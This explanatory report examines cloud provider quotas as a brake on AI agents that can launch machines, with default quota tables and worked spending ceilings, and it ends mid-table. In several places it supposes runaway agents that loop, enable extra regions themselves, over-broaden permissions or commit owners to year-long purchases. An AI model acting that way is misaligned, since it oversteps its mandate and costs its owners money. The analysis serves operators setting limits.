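# Cloud quotas and GPU limits as a brake on AI agents that provision infrastructure

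## What is a cloud quota, and why would it slow an agent?

Cloud providers rent out computers, storage and software services over the internet and bill customers for what they use. The industry calls the largest general providers hyperscalers, which here means Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure. A cloud quota is a limit that a provider enforces on a customer's resources or requests, such as the number of processor cores running at once or the number of requests per minute. A request that would exceed the quota usually fails, and Google Cloud warns customers that it will keep failing until they have enough quota.

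For years, the customer who ran into that refusal was a person or a script written by a person. Now it may be an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses its own steps toward a goal and carries them out with software tools. An agent with cloud credentials, which identify the customer to the provider, can order machines without anyone watching. If it misreads its task or repeats a step it should have run once, the provider still charges for the result. Quotas matter here because they apply without anyone having to switch them on. AWS sets default quotas in every region when a customer opens an account, according to its *Amazon EC2 service quotas*.

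### How an agent orders a machine

The control plane is the provider's interface for creating, changing and deleting resources. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* gives launching a virtual machine (a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer) as an example. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* classes logging in to a virtual machine by remote desktop as a data-plane operation. Machine quotas apply when an agent creates or starts a machine, and don't restrict what that machine then computes.

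Providers now offer agents direct access to the control plane. In late 2025, AWS (2025) previewed a server built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. AWS suggested that an AI assistant could use it for tasks such as creating virtual machines on Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2). AWS (2026) opened the server for general use in May 2026 and charges only for the resources that agents use. According to its launch blog post, one tool in the server can execute any of more than 15,000 AWS operations with the user's existing credentials.

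Google Cloud describes its counterpart in *Use the Compute Engine remote MCP server*. One sample prompt there is a plain English request for a machine with an Nvidia T4, a GPU (graphics processor) of the kind that AI work needs. The tool behind that prompt requires a project, a zone and a name for the machine, while the GPU is optional. If the agent leaves out the machine type, Google Cloud supplies a modest one. The tool's description mentions no field for a price or a budget.

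### What a quota counts

Providers set most quotas per unit of billing and management, which is an account on AWS, a project on Google Cloud, or a subscription on Azure. All the people and software working in that unit share the same quota, so a busy agent can use up what people need.

Most machine quotas also apply to a single region, a geographic location of data centres, so usage in one region doesn't count against the quota in another. An agent that can launch machines in ten regions, with a quota of 100 cores in each, can therefore use 1,000 cores. For some new accounts and projects, Google Cloud adds a second quota that covers all regions combined. In Google's example, a project with 48 cores left in one region but 32 left overall can launch only 32. Each additional project also comes with its own quotas, though Google limits how many projects a user may create.

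The usual unit is the vCPU, a virtual processor core. An instance is a rented virtual machine, and an instance family is a group of machine types that share a quota. AWS (2019) introduced counting in vCPUs to simplify its limits, with one quota for all the ordinary families and a separate one for each specialised family, such as GPU machines. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* gives the example of an ordinary quota of 256 vCPUs, which lets a customer run 32 machines of 8 vCPUs each or 16 machines of 16. AWS counts its GPU machines in vCPUs too. Google counts the GPUs themselves, and its newer GPU machines need no processor quota. On Azure, a new machine must fit within both its family's quota and a regional total, according to Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas*.

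AWS does not count stopped machines toward its on-demand quotas, but Azure counts them even after the customer has deallocated them (released the hardware). An agent on Azure therefore has to delete machines to make room.

A customer pays a fixed price for an on-demand machine and keeps it until they release it. Spot machines are cheaper, but the provider may take them back. At Google, spot machines count against the standard quota until a project requests a separate quota for them.

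The quotas described so far are allocation quotas, which cap how much of a resource a customer may have at once. A rate quota instead caps how many requests a customer may make in a period.

A default quota is the value a provider publishes for accounts in general, and an applied quota is the value in force on a particular account. (The glossary in AWS's *What is Service Quotas?* uses "applied quota" only for a value that someone has already raised.) The two can differ even if nobody has requested a change, because AWS automatically increases on-demand quotas as an account uses more, and Google may do the same. An agent running in an old, busy account may therefore have much higher limits than the published defaults.

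Most of the quotas that matter here are adjustable, meaning that the customer can ask for more. Others are fixed, such as Google's "system limits", which include maximum file sizes. Azure lists some quotas as non-adjustable, but Microsoft still invites customers to open a support request for them.

### Four checks on one launch request

Suppose an agent asks for ten large machines in one region. The provider can refuse for any of four reasons, and AWS has a different error for each. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* lists most of them, and its *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* covers hardware shortages.

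| Check | What decides it | What plays no part | Error on AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who is asking, and for which action on which resource | How many machines already run | UnauthorizedOperation |
| Request rate | How fast requests have been arriving | What the machines cost | RequestLimitExceeded |
| Allocation quota | Units in use plus units requested | Price, purpose, money already spent | VcpuLimitExceeded |
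| Capacity | Free hardware of that type in that place | The customer's remaining quota | InsufficientInstanceCapacity |

The customer controls permissions. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting API request errors*, users and roles cannot create EC2 resources until someone grants them permission. But a simple grant doesn't limit how many machines they can create. Google recommends a separate identity for agents, and AWS lets an administrator restrict its MCP server to read-only actions while the human user keeps the right to make changes. Operators may not use these controls, however. AWS also says that agents without up-to-date guidance write access policies "far broader than necessary", so permissions in infrastructure built by an agent may be looser than its owner thinks.

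The rate check applies to an agent as it does to any other user. AWS throttles EC2 requests for each account in each region, refusing those that arrive too fast. The same rules apply to third-party applications, command-line tools and AWS's own web console, according to AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*. For launches, AWS also counts the machines in each request. Azure requests pass through a common management layer called Resource Manager, which Microsoft says authenticates and authorises them before forwarding them to the right service. Resource Manager and the service each apply their own rate quotas, according to Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests*. An agent that exceeds a rate quota only has to wait, often for seconds.

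Waiting does not help with an allocation quota if the machines already running stay up. The provider adds the units requested to the units in use and refuses the request if the total exceeds the quota. In Google's example, the quota is 100 machines and 99 are in use, so a request for ten more fails, although a request for one would succeed. The agent can ask for less, delete something, try a region or machine family with quota left, or get the quota raised.

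That sum counts only vCPUs, which is the main weakness of a quota as a brake on spending. A vCPU in a machine with a lot of memory costs more than one in a standard machine, but each counts as one. A vCPU running a needless duplicate of a job also counts the same as one serving paying customers. The sum doesn't include past spending either, so an account that has used its full quota for a month can keep doing so for another.

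Even a request well within quota can fail if no machine is free. Microsoft calls quota a subscription's "permission to deploy" and checks separately whether the hardware is available. A shortage can stop an agent this way, most often when it requests GPUs.

### Why providers have quotas

Cloud providers have limited hardware, and many customers may want it at the same time. Google presents quotas mainly as a way to keep use fair and prevent sudden spikes from overloading its services. Microsoft also cites the risk of deceptive or inappropriate consumption, and AWS's *Manage service quotas and constraints* links limits on request rates to protection from abuse.

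Quotas are also meant to protect customers from their own mistakes. AWS's *Introducing Service Quotas* (2019) lists protection from "unintentional spend" alongside reliable service. For new accounts, AWS says quotas make a large bill from a sudden spike in usage less likely. Microsoft also mentions guarding against mistaken consumption and deployments of the wrong size.

None of these explanations mentions AI agents, and AWS gave its reasons in 2019, years before it offered a server for agents. Quotas protect against a runaway agent as a side effect. The agent looks to the provider like any other unexpected surge, and the quota stops it at the same limit.

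It is doubtful that that number suits the purpose, because managing hardware and protecting a customer's bank balance call for different numbers. A provider can manage hardware by knowing what it can supply, but to protect a customer it would need to know how much that customer can afford to lose, which a count of vCPUs doesn't measure. For example, automatic increases give a higher quota to accounts that use more. This makes sense for planning capacity, but heavy use is no evidence that the owner could afford a larger accident.

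### Measuring the damage

Budget alerts and spending caps are easy to confuse with quotas. A budget alert notifies someone when spending reaches a chosen amount, but it does not stop anything. With a spending cap, the provider stops or pauses services when spending reaches the limit.

A quota contains no sum of money, but it does imply a maximum rate of spending. Take the number of units that the quota allows, multiply by the hourly price of the most expensive machines that fit under it, and add up the results for every family and region that the agent can reach. Call the total R, in dollars per hour. If T is the number of hours until someone stops the spending, then

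damage ≤ R × T

Suppose, for illustration, that a quota allows 100 vCPUs and the most expensive machines under it cost $0.10 per vCPU per hour. The maximum spending rate, R, is then $10 an hour. The owner loses at most $80 if they notice the spending after an eight-hour night, and up to $7,200 if they notice only when the monthly bill arrives, after 720 hours. With a quota of 1,000 vCPUs, the same month would cost up to $72,000.

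The bound covers only resources that a quota limits, and R has to reflect the highest quota applied during the period, since the provider may raise it. The bound also excludes purchases that commit the customer to future payments. AWS sells long-term reservations through the same interface as everything else, and an agent with permission to buy one can commit the customer to a year's rent in a single request. T covers the time until the machines stop. Shutting down the agent doesn't end it, because whatever the agent launched keeps running and costing money until someone turns it off.

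## How much can a new account launch by default?

A new AWS account can typically run 5 vCPUs of ordinary machines in each region and no GPU machines, until AWS raises the quotas. On Azure, pay-as-you-go customers start with 20 vCPUs per region, and customers with an Enterprise Agreement, Microsoft's contract for large organisations, start with 350. Google Cloud describes its quotas in detail but gives no starting values.

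The Azure numbers in the table come from Microsoft's *Quota operations guide*, and the Google rows from Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas*. The AWS spot numbers come from AWS Fundamentals, an independent site.

| Provider | Resource | Default | Unit | Scope | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Standard families, on demand | 5 | vCPUs | Account, per region | August 2026 |
| AWS | GPU and other specialised families, on demand | 0 | vCPUs | Account, per region | August 2026 |
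| AWS | Spot machines | 5 for standard families, 0 for GPU families | vCPUs | Account, per region | May 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Processors | No figure given | vCPUs | Project, per region and machine type; some new projects also have a total for all regions | Undated |
| Google Cloud | GPUs | No figure given; the total for all regions is commonly 0 | GPUs | Project, per region and GPU model, plus a total for all regions | Undated |
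| Azure | Pay-as-you-go | 20 | vCPUs | Subscription, per region | Undated |
| Azure | Enterprise Agreement | 350 in total and 350 per family | vCPUs | Subscription, per region | Undated |

### AWS's defaults, now and in 2019

AWS divides its on-demand machines among ten quotas. The standard families, which include most general-purpose machines, share one quota with a default of 5 vCPUs. The other nine quotas all start at 0, according to AWS's guide to on-demand machines. They cover machines with GPUs (the G and P families), machines with AWS's own AI chips (Inf and Trn), and others such as machines with very large memories.

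These figures appear in the guide's editions for China and for the European Sovereign Cloud, which AWS runs separately from its other regions. AWS's *Amazon EC2 endpoints and quotas* gives no vCPU figures for the ordinary regions and refers readers to a guide to machine types. Red Hat's *Required AWS service quotas* lists the same default of 5 for ordinary AWS accounts, with the same identifying code as the China edition. Red Hat, which sells a service that runs clusters of machines on AWS, warns customers to request more quota because a cluster needs at least 32 vCPUs. AWS Fundamentals also lists 5 for the standard families and 0 for the GPU families. So 5 and 0 are very probably the defaults in the ordinary regions too.

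AWS may set the applied quota below the default on a new or little-used account. Around May 2026, a customer reported an applied quota of 1 vCPU in a question on AWS's forum titled *New AWS India account*. That was too low for the t3.micro the customer wanted, a free-tier machine that needs 2 vCPUs. This is one person's report, so it doesn't show how common such low quotas are.

The published defaults were far higher in 2019, when AWS began counting in vCPUs: 1,152 for the standard families and 128 for each specialised group. *AWS EC2 On-Demand Instance Limits* (2019), by Cloudsoft, a company that manages AWS accounts for clients, compares these defaults with the limits AWS actually applied. Cloudsoft found a limit of only 5 vCPUs, now the published default, on a fairly new account that had never run a machine. It suspected early problems in the new system.

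Another lightly used Cloudsoft account had limits of 4,032 vCPUs for standard machines and 804 for the P family. No one could have predicted either figure from the published table.

In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 FAQs* still listed the old defaults of 1,152 and 128 vCPUs, next to text describing the 2019 change as under way. The page includes a note that new accounts may start lower, but a reader who misses it will overestimate the standard default by a factor of 230. In *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances*, another question on AWS's forum, a user had seen 5 in the console and couldn't reconcile it with the FAQ.

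Old spot quotas also remain online. In August 2026, AWS's China site still listed 1,440 vCPUs for standard spot machines and 11 for the G family. *Supported Limits*, part of the documentation for awslimitchecker, a tool that compares an account's usage with its quotas, also lists 11 for the G family. An agent that plans from its training data without checking the account could easily rely on one of these numbers.

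Even the correct default may not match an established account's quota. When AWS switched to vCPU-based quotas, it said customers would be able to launch at least as many machines as before, so old accounts kept their earlier allowances, though Cloudsoft found that this didn't always hold. Past requests and automatic growth with use can raise an applied quota further. Separate AWS commands list an account's applied quotas and the defaults, so an operator can compare the two before giving an agent credentials.

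### Why an AWS quota of 1 doesn't buy one GPU

AWS measures GPU quotas in vCPUs rather than GPUs. The g4dn.xlarge, a small machine with one GPU, uses 4 vCPUs. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* gives the example of a G-family quota of 8, enough for two of these machines. Cloudsoft's lightly used account had a G-family quota of 920 vCPUs in 2019, enough for 230.

AWS measures this quota in vCPUs, but it is easy to mistake the unit for machines. A guide to requesting more quota from TU Delft, a Dutch university, shows the G-family quota at zero and advises readers to enter the number of machines they want. A researcher who entered 1 to get one g4dn.xlarge, which has 4 vCPUs, would still be 3 vCPUs short.

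*Unable to create an Windows-server 2022 instance with instance type G4dn.xlarge* is a forum post by a customer who had opened an AWS account a few hours earlier. AWS had finished verifying the account but refused the launch, citing a limit of 0 vCPUs for that group of machines. This is also a report of an applied quota, but here it matches the published default.

### What else a new AWS account can order

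The standard default of five vCPUs applies to each region separately, and none of AWS's vCPU quotas covers all regions together. AWS lists 34 regions outside those it runs for the US government, so an agent that can use all of them could launch 170 vCPUs, although the customer has to enable some of them first.

AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* describes vCPU quotas for Spot machines that are separate from the on-demand ones. If the Spot quota for standard families also starts at 5, as AWS Fundamentals lists, an agent can run 10 vCPUs in each region by using both kinds of machine.

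AWS also sells ways to reserve hardware, with varying default quotas. AWS Fundamentals lists 0 for Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPU machines for a fixed period, and 0 for dedicated hosts, which are whole physical servers. In 2019, Cloudsoft found a quota of about two for each type of dedicated host. For reserved instances, which are long-term payment commitments, AWS publishes a default of 20 purchases per region per month. The vCPU quotas don't apply to these purchases, so under the published defaults an agent that can't start an 8-vCPU machine may still be able to commit its owner to paying for twenty machines. AWS warns that new accounts may start with lower quotas here too.

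Storage is much less restricted than processors. Red Hat lists AWS defaults of 50 tebibytes of general-purpose disk and 50 application load balancers (which spread incoming traffic across machines) per region. A new account's tight processor limit is therefore a poor guide to what else an agent can create.

### Google Cloud: a limit per region and a limit on the total

Google Cloud sets separate processor quotas for different machine types in each region. Two common types, E2 and N1, share a quota, and most others have their own. An agent that has used up one quota can therefore switch to a machine type covered by another without leaving the region.

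Google Cloud's CPUS_ALL_REGIONS quota limits the total number of processors a project can use across all regions, but only some new projects have it, so an operator can't assume it is there. Projects on Google's free trial have their own quotas, which give limited access, but Google doesn't state the numbers.

Every new project has two layers of GPU quota. The first limits each GPU model in each region, and the second, GPUS_ALL_REGIONS, limits the total across all models and regions. A launch has to fit within both. For example, a project with a quota of one Nvidia T4 in each of five regions but a GPUS_ALL_REGIONS quota of 1 can run only one T4, and a request for a second fails in every region.

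GPUS_ALL_REGIONS, Google Cloud's quota for total GPUs across all regions, is commonly 0 on a new project, which rules out GPU machines whatever the regional quotas are. Customers who want a GPU must therefore check both the total and regional quotas and may have to request two increases. The total also limits at least one kind of spot machine. According to Google Cloud's *GPU quota*, spot machines that protect data while processing it need both a regional spot quota for H100 GPUs and enough room in the total.

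For some of its newest machines, including those with Nvidia's B200 and GB300 GPUs, Google lists no standard quota, only quotas for customers who commit to long-term use and for machines it may take back. An agent limited to ordinary on-demand machines can't get these GPUs on any project, new or old.

When Google changes a default quota, it does so gradually, and its console may show the new value before it takes effect. In Google's example, the console shows a quota of 300 firewall rules while the project's real quota is still 200. Google advises customers to check the quota with its command-line tool during such a change.

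### Azure: a regional total and a family quota

Azure's family quota and regional total both apply within a single region. If a family has F vCPUs in use, the region has U in use altogether, and an agent requests n more, then Azure requires

F + n ≤ family quota, and U + n ≤ regional quota

If an Enterprise Agreement subscription has a quota of 350 vCPUs for the region and 350 for each VM family, and already runs 300 vCPUs of D-series machines, a request for 64 vCPUs of E-series machines will fail. The request is within the E-series quota, but only 50 vCPUs remain in the regional quota. With these limits, one family at its maximum uses the entire regional quota. Microsoft's *Increase regional vCPU quotas* warns that the default regional total may not match the sum of the family defaults.

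Microsoft's operations guide is this report's only source for the figures of 20 and 350, and it advises customers to confirm their own quotas in Azure's portal. The guide gives D-series and E-series as examples of families with a default of 350. It doesn't specify whether GPU families get the same default, so it would be unwise to assume they do.

Microsoft also blocks some machine families for some types of subscription, in a whole region or in parts of it, even when the customer has quota left. Trial, student and developer subscriptions face more of these restrictions than enterprise ones. Customers have to ask for access separately, and Microsoft promises no response time. These restrictions may be harder for a runaway agent on a trial subscription to get past than the quota.

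### What counts towards each quota

Azure counts stopped machines towards its quotas, while AWS does not. On Google Cloud, a stopped machine frees its processor and GPU quota but still counts towards a regional limit on the number of machines, which Google sets at ten times the regular processor quota. An agent that keeps creating and stopping machines will therefore eventually hit a limit on Google Cloud, but the vCPU quota on AWS won't stop it.

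A capacity reservation holds hardware for a customer whether or not any machine uses it. AWS counts the reservation against the on-demand quota even while it is empty, and Google counts reservations towards its CPU and GPU quotas. An agent can therefore fill a quota without running anything. Azure's reserved instances don't add to the allowance, since they use the same standard quota as pay-as-you-go machines.

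Azure, like AWS, has a separate quota for spot machines. AWS counts both running spot machines and requests still waiting for one toward its quota. If an agent shuts down its spot machines but doesn't cancel the corresponding requests, those requests keep using quota until AWS detects the shutdown and closes them.

Once a Google Cloud project has a separate spot quota, its spot machines can use only that quota, and the project can't return to running them under the standard one. The change also raises the total an agent can launch, because spot machines no longer use up the standard quota.

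### Managed services have their own quotas

An agent can also get a lot of computing power without ordering a virtual machine, through managed services, where the cloud provider sets up and runs the machines. Some of these services have separate quotas. For example, Google counts GPUs used by Cloud Run, its service for running packaged programs on demand, separately from those in ordinary virtual machines.

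Azure's AI platform, Foundry, is better documented. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas for hub resources (classic)*, which covers the older version, lists a default of 24 to 300 cores per region, depending on the subscription. GPU families may start at 0. Foundry's quota is separate from the one for ordinary machines, so a pay-as-you-go customer who has used all 20 vCPUs there may still have 24 or more in Foundry. Deploying an open model from Microsoft's catalogue or creating a machine for development work uses the Foundry quota.

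Foundry also limits the number of computing resources in a region to 500 by default, but an agent would probably reach the core quota first.

An operator who checks only the virtual-machine quotas will therefore underestimate what an agent can launch. The maximum spending rate, R, has to include every managed service that the agent can access with its credentials.

### Three requests on a new account

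Suppose an agent on a new account asks for a machine with 4 vCPUs, then one with 48, then one with a single GPU. Nothing else is running, the hardware is available, and the agent has permission to launch all three. The table applies the published defaults to these requests, using the common starting value of 0 GPUs for Google.

| Request | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure, pay-as-you-go | Azure, Enterprise Agreement |
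|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 vCPUs | Passes: 4 is within 5 | Probably passes | Passes: 4 is within 20 | Passes: 4 is within 350 |
| 48 vCPUs | Fails: 48 exceeds 5 | Depends on the project | Fails: 48 exceeds 20 | Passes: 48 is within 350 |
| One GPU | Fails: 4 vCPUs exceed 0 | Fails: 1 GPU exceeds 0 | Uncertain | Uncertain |

On AWS, the first request would also fail if the account had the 1-vCPU quota that the customer in India reported. On Google Cloud, the 48-vCPU request would fail if the project had only 32 vCPUs left across all regions, as in Google's example. On Azure, the pay-as-you-go results assume that the family quota is no lower than the regional total. The GPU request would succeed only if the GPU family's quota were large enough and Microsoft allowed the subscription to use that family.

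The gap between the two Azure columns matters most if the agent gets stuck and keeps ordering the 4-vCPU machine. AWS refuses the second machine. Azure refuses the sixth for a pay-as-you-go customer, but only the 88th for an Enterprise Agreement customer.

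## How much could an agent spend within the default quotas?

An agent that filled AWS's default quota for ordinary machines in every automatically enabled region could spend about $4.28 an hour, or $3,084 in 30 days, at the price of a common general-purpose machine. On the same basis, it could spend at least $11,600 in 30 days on a pay-as-you-go Azure account and $203,000 on one with an Enterprise Agreement. These are theoretical maximums for virtual machines only. Databases, data warehouses and long-term purchases have separate limits, some of them far looser.

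### How to calculate the ceiling

Written out over every region and quota that the agent can use, the maximum spending rate is:

R = sum of (units allowed × highest hourly price per unit)

R × T leaves out advance payments and long-term commitments. If C is their total cost, the ceiling over T hours becomes

damage ≤ R × T + C

This section uses the price of AWS's general-purpose m7i machines. In July 2026, *AWS m7i.8xlarge Price*, from the cloud price tracker Holori, listed 32 vCPUs in AWS's Northern Virginia region at $1.6128 an hour. *m7i.large*, from Vantage, another price tracker, lists 2 vCPUs at $0.1008 an hour. Both work out at $0.0504 per vCPU per hour, so the size of the machines doesn't affect the total.

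Google and Microsoft set their own prices, but this estimate uses one price for all three providers to isolate the effect of the quotas. An agent that chose memory-heavy machines, which cost more per vCPU, could exceed the AWS totals below.

### Ordinary machines on a new account

AWS's *Enable or disable Amazon Web Services Regions in your account* lists 17 regions that are on in every ordinary account and can't be turned off by the customer. With the default quota of 5 vCPUs in each, an agent has 85 vCPUs in total. The smallest m7i has 2 vCPUs, so an agent using only that family would leave one vCPU unused in each region and spend $3.43 an hour, instead of the $4.28 that all 85 would cost.

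Another 17 regions are off by default, and enabling them is free. An agent with AWS's EnableRegion permission can enable them itself, usually within minutes, which doubles its allowance to 170 vCPUs.

Turning a region back off doesn't stop the spending, because AWS blocks the customer's access to the resources there but leaves them in place and keeps charging for them. An owner who disabled a region to stop a runaway agent would have to enable it again to delete what the agent had built.

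Some Google Cloud projects also have a limit on total vCPUs across all regions, which can greatly reduce how much an agent could spend. Suppose a project has 48 vCPUs left in each of ten regions. Without an overall limit, the agent could run 480 vCPUs for $24.19 an hour. With 32 left overall, as in Google's example, it could run only 32 for $1.61 an hour, however many regions it used. In *Increase CPUS_ALL_REGIONS quota*, a post on Google's forum, kjbecker reported an overall limit of 12 vCPUs on one project.

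Azure's default quotas, like AWS's, apply per region, but they start higher. In its general list of Azure limits, Microsoft confirms defaults of 20 vCPUs per region on a pay-as-you-go subscription and 350 under an Enterprise Agreement. It describes the limit of 20 as a security measure against large deployments. The list names 16 regions and groups the rest as "other regions". An agent that could use all 16 would have 320 vCPUs on a pay-as-you-go subscription and 5,600 under an Enterprise Agreement.

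| Theoretical ceiling for ordinary machines | vCPUs | Per hour | Per day | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, new account, one region | 5 | $0.25 | $6.05 | $181 |
| AWS, new account, 17 default regions | 85 | $4.28 | $102.82 | $3,084 |
| AWS, new account, all 34 regions | 170 | $8.57 | $205.63 | $6,169 |
| Google Cloud, total of 12 for all regions | 12 | $0.60 | $14.52 | $435 |
| Google Cloud, total of 32 for all regions | 32 | $1.61 | $38.71 | $1,161 |
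| Azure, pay-as-you-go, one region | 20 | $1.01 | $24.19 | $726 |
| Azure, pay-as-you-go, 16 regions | 320 | $16.13 | $387.07 | $11,612 |
| Azure, Enterprise Agreement, one region | 350 | $17.64 | $423.36 | $12,701 |
| Azure, Enterprise Agreement, 16 regions | 5,600 | $282.24 | $6,773.76 | $203,213 |

Spot machines could double some of these totals. Microsoft gives pay-as-you-go customers a separate default of 20 spot vCPUs per region, and AWS's separate spot quota for standard machines probably starts at 5. A strict spending ceiling can't be calculated with a spot discount, because the discount can nearly disappear. DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge*, which tracks the price of one large GPU machine, shows spot prices in a single region ranging from $16.53 to $54.38 an hour, with the highest only 1% below the on-demand price.

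### An established account and a GPU machine

An older AWS account might have an applied quota of 1,152 standard vCPUs in one region, the default that Cloudsoft recorded in 2019. That is enough to run 36 of the 32-vCPU machines, for a theoretical maximum of $58.06 an hour, $1,393 a day or $41,804 over 30 days. If the other 16 default regions still had 5 vCPUs each, they would add about $4 an hour.

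AWS gives new accounts a GPU quota of 0, so an agent can't spend anything on GPUs until AWS raises it. The p5.48xlarge, which has eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, needs a quota of 192 vCPUs. Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* listed it at $55.04 an hour in April 2026, and DoiT lists the same price. Running one for 30 days would cost $39,629, nearly as much as all 36 ordinary machines. Per vCPU, it costs 5.7 times as much as an m7i.

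A customer who gets 192 vCPUs of quota for this machine can use that quota for other machines. AWS says customers can switch machine types within the P family after a quota increase, and gives the example of replacing two older machines with one p6-b200.48xlarge. That machine has eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, and Cloudchipr's *p5.48xlarge* listed it at $113.93 an hour in March 2026. Even within the P5 range, twelve one-GPU machines fit under the same quota and together cost 50% more than the single eight-GPU machine.

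| What uses 192 vCPUs | Per hour | Per day | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six m7i.8xlarge, no GPUs | $9.68 | $232.24 | $6,967 |
| One p5.48xlarge, eight H100s | $55.04 | $1,320.96 | $39,629 |
| Twelve p5.4xlarge, one H100 each | $82.56 | $1,981.44 | $59,443 |
| One p6-b200.48xlarge, eight B200s | $113.93 | $2,734.39 | $82,032 |

The theoretical spending ceiling for the P-family quota is therefore at least the $82,032 in the last row, even if the owner had the cheaper machine in mind. The ceiling also changes with AWS's prices. According to AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances*, the on-demand price of P5 machines fell by 44% in June 2025, which cut the ceiling for an agent using them by the same proportion, although the quota stayed the same.

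### What would change these totals

These sums assume that the account has the published default or the stated quota, that the hardware is available, and that every machine starts at once and runs for the whole period. Lower applied quotas would reduce the sums most directly. The customer in India with a quota of 1 vCPU couldn't have run even the smallest m7i. *Automatically-generated 0-value compute quotas*, a forum post, describes a failed attempt to launch a machine on Google Cloud in a region where the project had no listed quota for that type. A new quota of 0 then appeared for that region and type. If Google does this often, counting regions will overstate what an agent can use. Microsoft's restrictions on machine families have a similar effect for some Azure subscriptions.

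The 30-day figures also depend on the provider continuing to extend credit, because providers generally bill for machines after use. If the provider held a new account for a payment check or suspended it after a card failed, T would be less than 720 hours and the total would be lower.

Assuming a fixed quota could understate the possible spending. AWS can raise quotas automatically, so an agent that kept its quota full for a month might finish with a higher one.

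### Databases and data warehouses

AWS's *Quotas and constraints for Amazon RDS* lists a default limit of 40 databases per region, or 20 in Mumbai, for RDS, the company's managed database service. That allows 660 databases across the 17 default regions. Each database counts as one toward the limit, regardless of its size.

The quota limits the number of databases, so the cost depends on their size. If each database cost the same as an m7i machine of its size, 40 databases with 2 vCPUs each would cost $4.03 an hour. Forty with 32 vCPUs each would cost $64.51 an hour, or $46,449 over 30 days, in a single region. That exceeds the ceiling for the established account with 1,152 vCPUs, yet the default of 40 databases applies even to accounts that can run only 5 vCPUs of ordinary machines. With 660 of the larger databases, the theoretical ceiling would be $1,064 an hour, or $766,000 over 30 days.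 RDS has its own prices, and AWS may give new accounts fewer than 40 databases, so these figures show only how loosely a cap on the number of databases limits spending.

Data warehouses, which are databases for analysing large volumes of data, have a similar gap. AWS's *Quotas and limits in Amazon Redshift* gives a default quota of 200 nodes (the machines that make up a warehouse) per region, regardless of their size.

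Redshift also has a serverless version, in which AWS runs the machines and the customer chooses computing capacity in units called RPUs. The quota on an account's base capacity is 3,200 RPUs or 1.5 times its highest total in the previous six months, whichever is greater. At 3,200 RPUs, each cent in the hourly price of an RPU adds $32 an hour to the maximum cost, or $23,040 over 30 days.

An agent can raise this quota just by using it. If it sets up 3,200 RPUs, the formula allows 4,800, and once it reaches 4,800, the limit rises to 7,200. AWS stops any single query on the serverless version after just under 24 hours, but an agent stuck in a loop could start another.

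### Storage and web hosting

Storage quotas can limit the number of disks or their total capacity, but only a capacity limit does much to restrain spending. Microsoft allows 50,000 premium solid-state disks per subscription in each region, and the largest holds 32,767 gibibytes, for a total of about 1.6 billion gibibytes. An agent is unlikely to get that much hardware, so in practice the quota puts no useful limit on the bill. For a newer kind of premium disk, Microsoft also caps total capacity at 102,400 gibibytes by default.

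AWS limits storage to 100,000 gigabytes across all RDS databases in a region. This limit excludes Aurora, one of AWS's own database systems, where each cluster can grow to 128 tebibytes.

Azure's App Service runs websites and other applications on whole machines that Microsoft manages. Microsoft allows 100 hosting plans in each resource group (a folder for related resources) and up to 30 machines in each plan at the newer premium levels. One resource group could hold 3,000 machines, and a subscription can have 980 resource groups. At the price of the smallest m7i, those 3,000 machines would cost $302 an hour and $217,728 over 30 days. This theoretical ceiling is based only on the listed limits, and Azure may well refuse requests long before an agent reaches it.

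Azure's Foundry platform has a separate default quota of 24 to 300 vCPUs per region. A subscription could use it to spend a smaller additional amount, between $1.21 and $15.12 an hour in each region at the m7i price.

### Functions and AI models

Serverless functions are short programs that the provider runs on request, usually charging for the time they take. The relevant quota limits how many can run at once, so the most an agent could spend on them per hour is that limit multiplied by the hourly cost of the largest function the customer can create.

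Providers usually charge for AI models by the token, a piece of text that the model reads or writes, so a rate quota on tokens per minute also limits spending. Suppose an account may use 1 million tokens a minute at $10 per million. Its theoretical maximum spending is $600 an hour, or $432,000 over 30 days, without any virtual machines. An agent that calls a model in a loop could approach this limit more easily than it could fill thousands of servers, because calling models is already part of what agents do.

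Leaving regions disabled doesn't limit this spending. Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, has a cross-region inference feature that may send a request to any region within the customer's chosen geography. AWS says this includes regions the customer has never enabled.

### Licences and other hourly charges

The operating system can add to the price of a machine without using any more vCPUs. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists software prices for its large GPU machines. On a machine with eight H100s, standard Linux is free, Red Hat Enterprise Linux costs $1.84 an hour, and the Red Hat version with high-availability features costs $3.86 an hour, or $2,779 over 30 days. The machine is so expensive that even the $3.86 adds only 7% to its on-demand price. The basic Red Hat licence costs just under a cent per vCPU per hour, and at that rate it would add 19% to the price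 of an m7i.

AWS's database quota is one of the few default quotas that get stricter as the price rises. Customers can run 40 databases using free software such as PostgreSQL, but only 10 with an Oracle licence included in the price and 10 for each edition of Microsoft's SQL Server.

AWS's T2 and T3 machines come with an allowance of processor time, which they can exceed in "unlimited" mode for an extra fee. AWS's *Amazon EC2* pricing lists that fee as $0.05 per vCPU per hour on Linux and $0.096 on Windows. The Linux fee nearly equals the full price of an m7i vCPU. If an agent filled its 85 vCPUs with these machines and kept them busy, the fee could add as much as $4.25 an hour to the bill on Linux or $8.16 on Windows.

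### Purchases that can't be switched off

Long-term commitments make up most of C, the part of the ceiling that doesn't depend on how quickly someone notices. With a Savings Plan, an AWS customer gets lower prices by committing to spend a fixed amount per hour for one or three years. The customer owes that amount whether or not any machine runs.

The table uses Holori's prices for the more flexible type of plan with no upfront payment. Each row shows the cost of running one machine continuously.

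| Savings Plan for one machine | Hourly commitment | Term | Total commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| m7i.8xlarge, 32 vCPUs | $1.1849 | 1 year | $10,380 |
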